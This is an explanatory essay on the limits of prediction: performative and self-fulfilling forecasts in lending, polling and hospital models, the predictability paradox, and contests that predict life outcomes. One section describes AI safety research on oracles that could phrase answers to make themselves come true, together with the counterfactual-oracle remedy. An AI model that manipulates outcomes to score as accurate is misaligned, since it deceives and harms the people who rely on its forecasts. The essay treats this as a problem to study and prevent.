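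The bans may also have had a simpler motive. Around the year 200, the Christian writer Tertullian asked who would need to inquire into the emperor's health except someone plotting against him or hoping to gain by his death. By that reasoning, asking was itself evidence of treason, which would explain why the law threatened the client as well as the seer.

Véliz sees a correlation between Rome's obsession with divination and the fall of the Republic. But Roman magistrates had read the flight of birds before elections and battles for centuries while the Republic flourished.

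### What an analogy with oracles can prove

The sociologist Elena Esposito makes a more careful comparison in *Artificial Communication* (2022) and earlier essays. Traditional statistics describes populations and does not settle individual cases. Algorithmic forecasts, like a diviner's answers, address a particular person at a particular moment, and people can use them without an explanation of why they should be right. Esposito also stresses that diviners assumed a hidden order in which the future was already set, whereas an algorithm's forecast helps shape the future. Finding out how often that happens in deployed systems would require checking their records. A forecast addressed to one person may still be based on data about a group, as Neil's 30% is.

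People consulted the oracle at Delphi for about a thousand years, including rulers of powerful cities who had good reason to want accurate advice. Prestige, wealthy customers and long use are therefore poor evidence that a source can predict the future, and this applies to AI companies too. Comparing AI with oracles also suggests where to look for problems, such as who words the question, who keeps the records and who profits from the answer.

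Models are opaque, authoritative and useful to the powerful, as oracles were, but this doesn't show that their forecasts are inaccurate, because a single institution can produce both good and bad forecasts. In the seventh century BC, the scholars who served the Assyrian king Esarhaddon could often tell when a lunar eclipse was possible. They also taught that certain eclipses foretold the king's death. When one of those occurred, the court put a substitute on the throne for up to a hundred days and then killed him, so that the omen would fall on him instead of the king. Anyone could check the eclipse forecasts by watching the moon, but nobody could test the prediction about the king, because the court killed the substitute whether or not the omen was right.

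## Mathematical results: predictions that change what they predict

When people act on a forecast, they make it harder to test, as the Assyrian court did by killing its substitute kings. Social scientists in the twentieth century worried about the more basic problem of whether a forecast can still come true if people change their plans because of it.

A forecast that changes what it predicts can usually still be accurate, which is more than one would expect from Véliz's argument. But the same mathematics implies that a forecaster can have a perfect record without having found anything out.

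### Forecasts that stay true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his thesis that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast could make it false. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives the classic example, taken from an earlier philosopher. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe him and plant other crops, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

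The economist could adjust his figure for the farmers' reaction, but they will react to the new figure too, so he has to adjust it again, and so on. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that he can sometimes publish a figure that is still correct after the farmers react to it. Simon had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025).

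The proofs rely on a fixed point, which is a value that a process returns unchanged. Simon applied the idea to elections. When a pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, some voters may switch in response, perhaps to join the winning side or to help the underdog. On a graph with the published forecast along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the resulting share of the vote up the side, the forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. The candidate's share can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. If the pollster publishes the figure at that point, she will be right even though voters have reacted to it.

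To publish a forecast that stays correct after people react to it, a pollster has to know how the outcome depends on the published forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani thought that anyone who can predict accurately in private can work this out, because she must already know how people form expectations and act on them.

Harel doubts that the curve is usually free of jumps. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Newspapers round their polls, and shoppers treat $40 as much more than $39.99. A curve with a jump may pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it, and then no published figure comes true. Small jumps matter less, because a pollster who publishes the figure where the jump occurs will be off by at most the size of the jump.

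Harel also argues that some reactions to forecasts are too creative to foresee. If astronomers announce that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days, an engineer may invent a way to stop it. This resembles Popper's argument about future discoveries, which Véliz endorses. Harel admits that this unpredictability limits private forecasts as well as public ones, though an alarming forecast may make an invention more likely.

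### A lender that raises its own default rate

Unlike wheat forecasts, which are self-defeating, forecasts of loan default may be self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it thinks the applicant is risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 similar borrowers, of whom 10% would default at its standard rate. It starts to announce a default risk for them and to charge more interest the higher the announced risk. Each percentage point of announced risk adds 0.6 of a point to the real one:

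actual default rate = 0.10 + 0.60 × announced risk

The lender's analysts fit their first model to old records and announce a risk of 10%. Interest rates rise, and 16% of borrowers default. The analysts decide the model is out of date, retrain it on the new records and announce 16%. This time 19.6% default, so they announce 19.6%, and 21.8% default. Each retraining closes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 25%, and after six retrainings the announced risk is above 24%. At 25%, retraining would no longer change the forecast, because 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.25.

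The model is now perfectly calibrated, but the lender has caused three-fifths of the defaults that it correctly predicts. The model's use raised the number of defaults from 1,000 to 2,500. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find no fault, and the analysts could reasonably conclude that their borrowers were riskier than they first thought.

The forecasts leading up to 25% offer evidence of feedback that the final figure does not. If 25% of the borrowers had been going to default whatever the lender announced, the first retraining would have moved the forecast straight from 10% to 25%. A slow climb, with outcomes always slightly above the forecasts, suggests feedback, though a worsening economy could look similar. A lender that bought the finished model from a vendor and began at 25% would see no climb.

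### Stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues turned examples like this into a general theory. Developers of ordinary machine-learning models assume that the world stays the same, and look for the model with the lowest average error on cases from one unchanging source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, a rule that gives, for each model, the cases and outcomes that would result if people used it. In the lender's case the map is the formula above. They call a model's average error on the outcomes it brings about its performative risk:

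PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the set of the model's adjustable numbers, D is the distribution map, Z is a single case and ℓ is the error on that case. Because θ appears twice, a developer who adjusts the model to reduce its error also changes the cases on which that error is measured.

This leads to two different standards for a good model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that this one brings about, so retraining leaves it as it is. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself bring about. The lender's stable forecast is 25%. With the Brier score as the measure of error, its optimal forecast is quite different:

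| Announced risk | Borrowers who default | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.138 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.300 |

Announcing that nobody will default gets the best score. That forecast isn't calibrated, since 10% of borrowers do default, but it keeps defaults rare, and rare events are easy to score well on.

In this example the optimal forecast, which in this theory means only the most accurate one, is also the best for the borrowers, but that is a coincidence. Suppose each percentage point of announced risk raised the actual risk by 0.85 points. Announcing 0% would still score 0.10, but announcing 100% would get a better score of 0.05, because 95% of the borrowers would then default. A lender that cared only about accuracy would therefore announce 100%, despite the harm to its borrowers.

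Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if small changes to the model have small enough effects on outcomes and the measure of error is suitably curved. In that case, stable and optimal models are also close to each other, and closer when the feedback is weaker. Without such conditions, retraining may never reach a stable model. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts a jam, so the chance of a jam is 100% minus the forecast chance. If the app forecasts 20%, the true chance is 80%, and if its developers retrain it to forecast 80%, the true chance becomes 20%. Retraining keeps alternating between these forecasts and never reaches 50%, which would be correct.

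Researchers disagree about how developers should handle feedback. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes two views distinguished by Khosrowi, who criticizes both. On the appraisal view, developers may welcome the influence of forecasts and use it for good ends. On the mitigation view, they should model people's responses and correct for them. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) objects to the search for an equilibrium and argues that institutions should judge a model by comparing its effects with those of their previous practice. The lender's case supports this argument, because the only advantage of 25% is that retraining stops there. But if an institution values a forecast for its effects, the forecast's success is no longer evidence that anyone knew what would happen.

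### Calibration however people react

Earlier proofs that a forecaster can find a stable model assumed that outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, but they often don't. School counsellors, for example, may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success is below a cut-off, so the outcome jumps at the cut-off. Perdomo's 2025 theorem shows that a forecaster can find calibrated forecasts however outcomes respond, smoothly or not. The forecaster doesn't need to know the response in advance, and needs little more computing than ordinary machine learning does. The theorem assumes that outcomes stay within a fixed range and that the forecast affects only the outcome, not the facts about the person that the forecaster uses.

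The forecaster records the error of each forecast it makes. Before each new forecast, it adds up its past errors, giving the most weight to similar cases and to forecasts close to the one it is considering. If forecasts near 30% have tended to be too low and forecasts near 40% too high, it looks for a value between them at which the errors balance and announces that value. Even an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome can't make the errors accumulate in one direction. After enough rounds the forecaster stops learning, and for each new case it picks one of its past forecasting rules at random. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The forecasts can be calibrated within groups, such as smokers or people under 25, as well as overall.

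Morgenstern was therefore too pessimistic. Forecasts of people's behaviour can be calibrated even though people react to them, but a calibrated forecast can still be of very little use.

Suppose a housing agency publishes each applicant's chance of getting a flat and then holds a draw with those odds. If it announces 5% for a group of applicants, about 5% of them get a flat, and if it announces 70%, about 70% do. A graph of the actual rate against the announced chance lies along the diagonal, so every possible announcement is calibrated. If the agency announces only 0% and 100%, its Brier score is a perfect zero, which makes it an oracle in the machine-learning sense. Yet the agency has decided who gets a flat rather than found it out.

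In Anscombe's example, a shopper buys what is on his list, while a detective following him writes down what he buys. The agency's announcements are like the shopper's list, and a good forecaster's are like the detective's. Checking calibration can't distinguish them, because it only compares the list with the basket, and both lists match.

Perdomo's own example shows how uninformative a calibrated forecast can be. An event's probability is one point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is more than 50%. No single forecast is calibrated, because the true probability is always one point away. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a hair above 50% is right on average, and passes any check that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. But the Brier score is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting 50% on a coin toss, and the forecasts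 explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster had announced 0% instead, the event would have happened only 1% of the time and the Brier score would have been 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such cases has to steer outcomes as well as match them. This follows if the aim is a low score, but then the score can't show whether the forecaster knew anything. Perdomo remarks that someone who saw only the forecasts and outcomes might think the forecaster had no influence on events and was "just a great predictor".

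Whether a forecaster discovered an outcome or caused it depends on what would have happened if they had announced a different forecast or none. Ordinary records don't show this because each case gets only one announcement. Finding out requires varying the announcements at random, or withholding some, and comparing the results.

### A device that does the opposite

Calibration concerns long runs of forecasts. A single yes/no prediction can be impossible to get right if the outcome depends on the prediction. If a predictor must press a button marked "lit" or "dark" to announce whether a lamp will be lit a minute later, an engineer can wire the lamp to do the opposite. The announcement will then be false even if the predictor knows every detail of the wiring and has unlimited computing power.

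Rummens and Cuypers (2009) set out the logic in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. If P is the prediction and A is the action, a correct prediction requires P = A, but the wiring ensures that A = not-P. The prediction would therefore have to satisfy P = not-P, which has no solution. On the pollster's graph, this means the curve jumps over the diagonal without meeting it.

The philosopher Michael Scriven started the debate about this paradox in 1965, and thought it revealed an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. In his version, a person with the same information and abilities as the predictor works out the unannounced prediction for himself and then defies it. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, presents the idea as a personal policy. Someone who claims to know all the laws of nature tells you what you are about to choose, and you have resolved to do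 the opposite of whatever you are told. Most people think they could adopt such a policy, and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966. As Rummens and Cuypers read them, the predictor could make a second, secret prediction that allows for the person's defiance, the person could allow for that one in turn, and whoever calculated faster would win. Rummens and Cuypers answer that a real prediction has to be made some time before the event. If the predictor must commit a full minute beforehand, the lamp has time to respond, so calculating faster doesn't help the predictor.

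They also reject Scriven's conclusion about people, since a lamp or a simple computer program can also do the opposite of what is predicted. Nor does the paradox show that the lamp's behaviour is undetermined. Suppose the predictor always presses "dark" when it can't find a correct answer. Then everybody who knows this, including the predictor, knows that the lamp will be lit, but the predictor can't truthfully announce it. It could still seal its real prediction in an envelope until afterwards, an option that Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013).

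The paradox therefore limits what a predictor can announce but leaves open how much it can know. The same is true of Iacona's neighbour if Mr Brown is a contrary man. This is a serious restriction for an oracle, because its purpose is to tell people things.

Perdomo's theorem guarantees calibrated forecasts however outcomes react to them. This doesn't contradict the paradox, because his forecaster may give probabilities and choose them at random. Suppose the engineer rewires the lamp to light up if the announced chance of its being lit is 50% or less, and to stay dark otherwise. Any fixed announcement is badly wrong, since the lamp is certain to be lit after 50% and certain to be dark after 51%. But if a forecaster picks at random between 50.0% and 50.1%, the lamp will be lit about half the time, as forecast. The forecasts are right on average, but each is off by about 50 points. Sorting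 them finely enough would show that the lamp was always lit after 50.0% and never after 50.1%, but Perdomo's guarantee does not cover checks that treat two almost identical forecasts in opposite ways. Being right on average is also little help to a pollster, because each election happens only once.

Few people always do the opposite of what is forecast, as the lamp does. Grunberg and Modigliani compared forecasting for such people to playing matching coins and having to show your coin first, but thought the case unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees, giving the example of firms whose prices are capped by a government. They might hold back supply on purpose so that the official forecast of adequate supply fails and the government raises the cap. This is plausible but, as Harel says, it would be hard to prove because the firms would hide it.

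A single borrower can't defy a risk score this way, for the same reason that Neil couldn't refute his. Many borrowers would have to change their behaviour to falsify it.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A medical prediction model can harm patients and appear more accurate because of that harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital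 has stopped treating the patients who would benefit most.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the usual measure of accuracy. This is the AUC, or area under the curve, the same ranking measure that researchers applied to COMPAS, with ties counting as half. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Before the model: all treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
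| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients have died, and the AUC has risen above the conventional standard of 0.70. Withholding treatment widened the gap between the two groups, so the model now more easily separates patients who survived from those who died.

The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors start giving them a drug that they had given to nobody before. The drug prevents many of the heart attacks, so the high-risk group's heart attack rate moves closer to everybody else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a harmful model could raise the AUC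 by more than 0.1 even when the treatment helped patients on average.

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would detect a change, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But a check of the heart model would also find a mismatch, so calibration can't show whether the change was for the better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it made no difference, either because doctors treat the same patients as before or because the treatment does nothing for the patients whose care has changed. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions.

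However, the two checks together are very useful for judging whether a forecaster found something out. The lender's forecast of 25% matches the records from after the lender started using the model, but not the records from before, when 10% of borrowers defaulted. The first check alone would have missed the feedback, but the second requires records from a time when nobody was acting on the forecast.

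Those records become scarce once a rule is in place. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical unit that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model puts some patients who have had stem-cell transplants below that line, so they go without the machine and do worse. If the technology improves enough to save them, nobody finds out, because none of them receives it. Even a patient who would have died anyway adds to the problem. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts that case as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction changed how the patient died.

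Van Amsterdam and colleagues' mathematical results cover a simple case, with one yes/no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the signs of harm are harder to interpret. They recommend testing the model in a trial that gives it to a randomly chosen group of clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

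### Forecasts that nobody reads

Some AI safety researchers have studied this problem for a much more capable system that answers any question about the future. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains the danger of building such a system to give whichever answer is most likely to come true. If the system can phrase its answers freely, the most reliable answer may be one that makes itself come true. The lender with the stronger feedback was an example, since its most accurate forecast was that everybody would default. But people who ask about future dangers want a warning that turns out false because they acted on it.

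Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. In a small, random share of cases, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everybody, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy. In the other cases, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. The reward has to follow a rule such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster scores best on average by giving its true estimate.

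In one test, a small neural network had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would have made a profit of 6 without a forecast instead makes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the published forecast. The network learned to predict almost exactly the profits companies would make if no one read its forecasts. It predicts 6 for this company, but once investors have read the forecast, the company makes 7.8. To be right after publication, the network would have had to predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

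In the lender's case, the counterfactual oracle's answer is 10%. The software hides the score for a few loans, the lender charges those borrowers the standard rate, and a tenth of them default. Retraining uses only these loans, so the forecast stays at 10% instead of climbing to 25%. A regulator can also use this answer to measure the damage done by pricing loans on the score. If 16% of the lender's other borrowers default when their loans are priced this way, the damage is six percentage points.

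But the lender still doesn't know what will happen to the loans that it prices on the score. The oracle gives a figure of 10%, and the actual figure turns out to be 16%. A finance director needs the second figure to decide how much money to set aside for losses.

The method also needs real cases in which nobody acts on the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Hiding answers can cause losses, but hiding few of them leaves little to learn from. If the lender hides one score in a hundred, only 100 of its 10,000 loans are informative. With about ten defaults among them, the true default rate could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 16%.

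Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second's answer. Credit markets already have this problem. If five lenders use similar models, hiding one lender's score doesn't show how the borrower would have fared without any scores.

Some researchers try to get the same answer without hiding anything. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) show in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that developers who know enough about the causes involved can estimate what would happen with the system switched off, partly from data collected while it is running. Under their assumptions, this forecast stays the same when developers re-estimate it, but it doesn't have the lowest performative risk. A simpler proposal, in *Artificial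 intelligence and medical futility*, is to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves less data.

A forecast that correctly states what would happen if nobody read it can still do harm when somebody does. The radiotherapy model learned from records made before anybody used it, so its 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours was the answer a counterfactual oracle would give. The hospital harmed these patients by taking that figure as a reason to stop giving them radiotherapy. It needed two forecasts for each patient, one with radiotherapy and one without, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that provide both. For these patients, the forecasts would have been 40% and 20%. But the hospital had always given everybody radiotherapy, so it could not have estimated the second figure from its own records.

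## Prediction contests: how far individual lives can be predicted

When a hospital or lender acts on its forecasts, it can change the outcomes, which makes it hard to tell how good the forecasts were. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for predictions of things that have already happened but that the forecasters can't look up. The score then measures only how much the forecasters could work out from the data.

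Machine-learning researchers often run prediction contests, in which an organiser gives every team the same records of the same people, along with the outcomes for some of them. The organiser withholds the other outcomes, which the teams predict by any method they like, and scores every entry with the same formula. If one research group fails, critics can say that it chose the wrong method, but that explanation is much weaker if a hundred groups fail with many different methods.

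### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge, the founding contest on life outcomes, used a study that has followed thousands of American children since their birth in large cities around 2000, with extra families in which the parents were unmarried. Researchers interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, and visited homes to test the children's vocabulary and measure their height and weight. By 2017 the study team had the answers from age 15, but no outside researcher had seen them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used that gap to set up the contest, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

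They gave the teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. Four of the outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), eviction from the home, and the household's material hardship, such as going hungry or missing bill payments. The other two were whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

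The organisers scored entries by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For a yes/no outcome, R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of the average prediction. The lender in the opening example had a Brier score of 0.16 on ten applicants, against 0.25 for predicting 50% for each of them, so its R² was 0.36.

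The best R² that any of the 160 teams achieved was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about a tenth compared with predicting the average for everyone. If children's grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, typically lie 0.7 points from the average, a model with an R² of 0.2 typically misses by about 0.63 points.

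Salganik and colleagues also built a simple benchmark from four variables that an expert chose: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries, many of them complex models that could use thousands of variables, were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many entries were worse.

The entries also resembled one another. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and combining entries barely improved the predictions. Most teams mispredicted the same families, usually those with outcomes far from the average, such as a child with very high or very low grades. Agreement among forecasters is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right, and that includes the agreement between the AI systems and the superforecaster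 about colds in 2040.

### Why the best model missed

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) conducted 114 interviews across 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the winning model had predicted. The lead interviewer in each case didn't know the child's grades or the prediction.

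Bella had a settled early childhood with married, employed parents. After she turned nine, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well working at the dining table, where his parents could watch him. He spent one term playing video games in the basement instead, and the study happened to record his grades for that term. He reported a grade average of 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, and his grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

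Lola did better than the model predicted. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble, and her grandparents' address had got her into a better school, but the survey hadn't recorded this help. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. At nine she had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, but this didn't capture that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police.

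Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts. Any model must give the same prediction to children whose recorded data are identical. The spread of those children's actual outcomes around their own average is the irreducible error, and the gap between that average and the model's prediction is the learning error:

average squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. Suppose children with identical records average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the model predicts 2.8. The irreducible part of the error is 0.6 squared, or 0.36, which would remain even with a perfect model. The learning part is the difference between 3.0 and 2.8, squared, or 0.04.

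"Irreducible" is slightly misleading, because it means irreducible with these data. A question about neighbours might have helped with Lola, and a finer scale might have helped with Hennessey. Nothing recorded by age nine would have shown that Charles would spend a term in the basement six years later, but a forecast made closer to the event might have predicted it.

Collecting data on more people reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error, while asking each person more questions reduces the irreducible error but makes learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations of values than there have ever been people, and the teams had grades for at most 2,121 children to learn from.

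These stories explain events after they happened, and a teenager who knows that her grades fell can usually find a cause. Other children lose a father and keep their grades up. But Lundberg and colleagues also report that the interviews revealed no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. This finding is more convincing than the stories, because hindsight should have made such a list easy to write.

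### Hundreds of outcomes

Predictions were also poor across a much larger set of outcomes than those six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (October 2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study, also at age 15. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

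Some outcomes were much more predictable:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

Most of the best-predicted outcomes change slowly or follow a familiar growth curve, so predicting them mainly requires information from age nine. Cantrell and colleagues found that a child's sex and height ranking at nine predicted height at 15 about as well as their whole procedure did. The median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01 across all outcomes, and only 0.06 even among the most predictable tenth. A forecast that a tall nine-year-old will be tall at 15 may well count as knowledge, but people can make it without predictive AI.

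Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the families, about 2,100, and are keeping the rest for a final check. They used standard methods, and an expert working on one outcome might do better. They predicted outcomes six years ahead, whereas social services often need predictions for the next few weeks or months, which are probably easier. In one way the test was easier than real use, because all the children belonged to the same generation and the models never had to predict a later period from an earlier one.

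### Models trained on national registers

A study of a few thousand families may be too small. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* that with highly detailed data "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". Their model, life2vec, uses Danish registers that cover about six million people. They turned each job record, pay level and hospital diagnosis from 2008 to 2015 into a short sentence in an artificial language, so that a life became a long text. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to fill in hidden words, and then to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016.

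The researchers measured life2vec's yes/no predictions with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the alternatives they tested, including actuarial life tables and other neural networks. The university's announcement, DTU's *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023), said that such a model could "even estimate the time of death". But life2vec estimates whether somebody will die within four years and doesn't give a date.

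Its accuracy also fell over those four years, so it predicted fewer of the later deaths. An earlier version of the paper, *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), lists the causes of death of five people the model had rated low-risk: two accidents, a brain cancer, a cervical cancer and a heart attack.

The life2vec model card, a fact sheet in the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, is more cautious than the announcement. In it, Savcisens and colleagues say they do not intend the model "as a tool to make judgments about specific individuals". They also rule out releasing it to the public or using it in government or private institutions, and they report that it performs very differently for people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere.

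In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi-2M to predict illness, using the records of 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study. The model takes a person's sex, weight, smoking, drinking and diagnoses in order, with the age at each diagnosis, and estimates the rate at which that person will develop each of more than 1,000 diseases, or die.

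Shmatko and colleagues scored Delphi-2M by AUC, the ranking measure other researchers used for COMPAS, comparing people of similar age. The average AUC over all diseases was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The AUC for death was 0.97, probably in part because a grave diagnosis often comes shortly before a death. The average was 0.67 on 1.9 million Danes, with no retraining, against 0.69 in a comparable British test. Delphi-2M did about as well as the standard clinical scores for heart disease and dementia, but worse than a single blood test for diabetes.

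Shmatko and colleagues also used the model to generate a medical future for each of more than 60,000 people from their records up to age 60, then compared it with what happened. Across the group, the generated futures closely matched the real disease rates at ages 70 to 75. For individuals, about 17% of the predicted diagnoses were correct in the first year and fewer than 14% after 20 years, compared with 12–13% for predictions based only on age and sex.

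Delphi-2M can therefore help a health service plan how many hospital beds it needs, but it reveals little about which patients will need them. Shmatko and colleagues write that its predictions are compatible with a range of outcomes for any one person, and they warn against interpreting them causally. The model also learned patterns that reflect how the records were made. For example, it predicts an eightfold higher rate of blood poisoning for people who have any hospital record, partly because doctors usually record blood poisoning in hospitals.

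### Rare outcomes

Life2vec's 0.41, Delphi-2M's 0.76 and the Challenge's 0.05 come from different measures, so comparing them directly is misleading. Suppose a model flags 70% of the people who will have some outcome and 10% of those who won't. Apply it to 10,000 people, first for an outcome that 100 of them will have, then for one that 5,000 will have:

| | Rare outcome (1%) | Common outcome (50%) |
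|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| R² | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Flagged people who have the outcome | 7% | 88% |

The model separates the two kinds of people equally well in both columns, so the AUC is the same. The other figures fall sharply when the outcome is rare, because the flagged group is then mostly false alarms. (The R² calculation uses each group's actual rate as its forecast.) For the same forecasts, a developer who wanted to impress could correctly quote an AUC of 0.80, and a critic could correctly quote an R² of 0.04. The bottom row matters most to someone who is flagged.

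Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because when only 1% of people have an outcome, forecasting that nobody will have it is right 99% of the time. Kuikka (2026), in *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment*, found a similar problem using Finland's population registers. The models' overall accuracy came from correct predictions about people with jobs. The models were wrong about most of the unemployed, whom a job scheme would want to find.

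Rarity explains only some of the Challenge's low scores. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, about 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction, 21% of caregivers had lost a job and 23% had taken job training. At those rates, forecasts that separated people as well as the forecasts in the table would have an R² of about 0.17 for eviction and 0.35 for the other two. The best entries scored about 0.05 on all three, so they were much worse at separating people.

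The sample sizes and outcomes still differ. Death and disease leave a trail of medical records, and age alone predicts them fairly well, whereas a layoff may depend on an employer whom the survey never interviewed. A fair test would use both kinds of data and both kinds of model to predict the same outcome.

### Predicting births

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023. One part used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other used the national registers of about six million people, with decades of records on their income, jobs, housing and relatives.

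The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines the share of parents whom a model finds with the share of its flagged people who become parents. It runs from 0 to 1:

| Best model | New parents it found | Flagged people who became parents | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Survey | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |

F1 also depends on how common the outcome is, and births were more common in the survey sample (22%) than in the registers (15%). When the organisers matched the rates, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still at least as high as the register model's. They then tested both models on the same people, and the register model made larger errors.

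The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. Registers contain much of what people have done but not what they have decided to do. Using the survey answer is like Anscombe's detective reading the shopper's list. A model that used only the answer about having a child scored 0.64, and 62% of the survey entries did no better.

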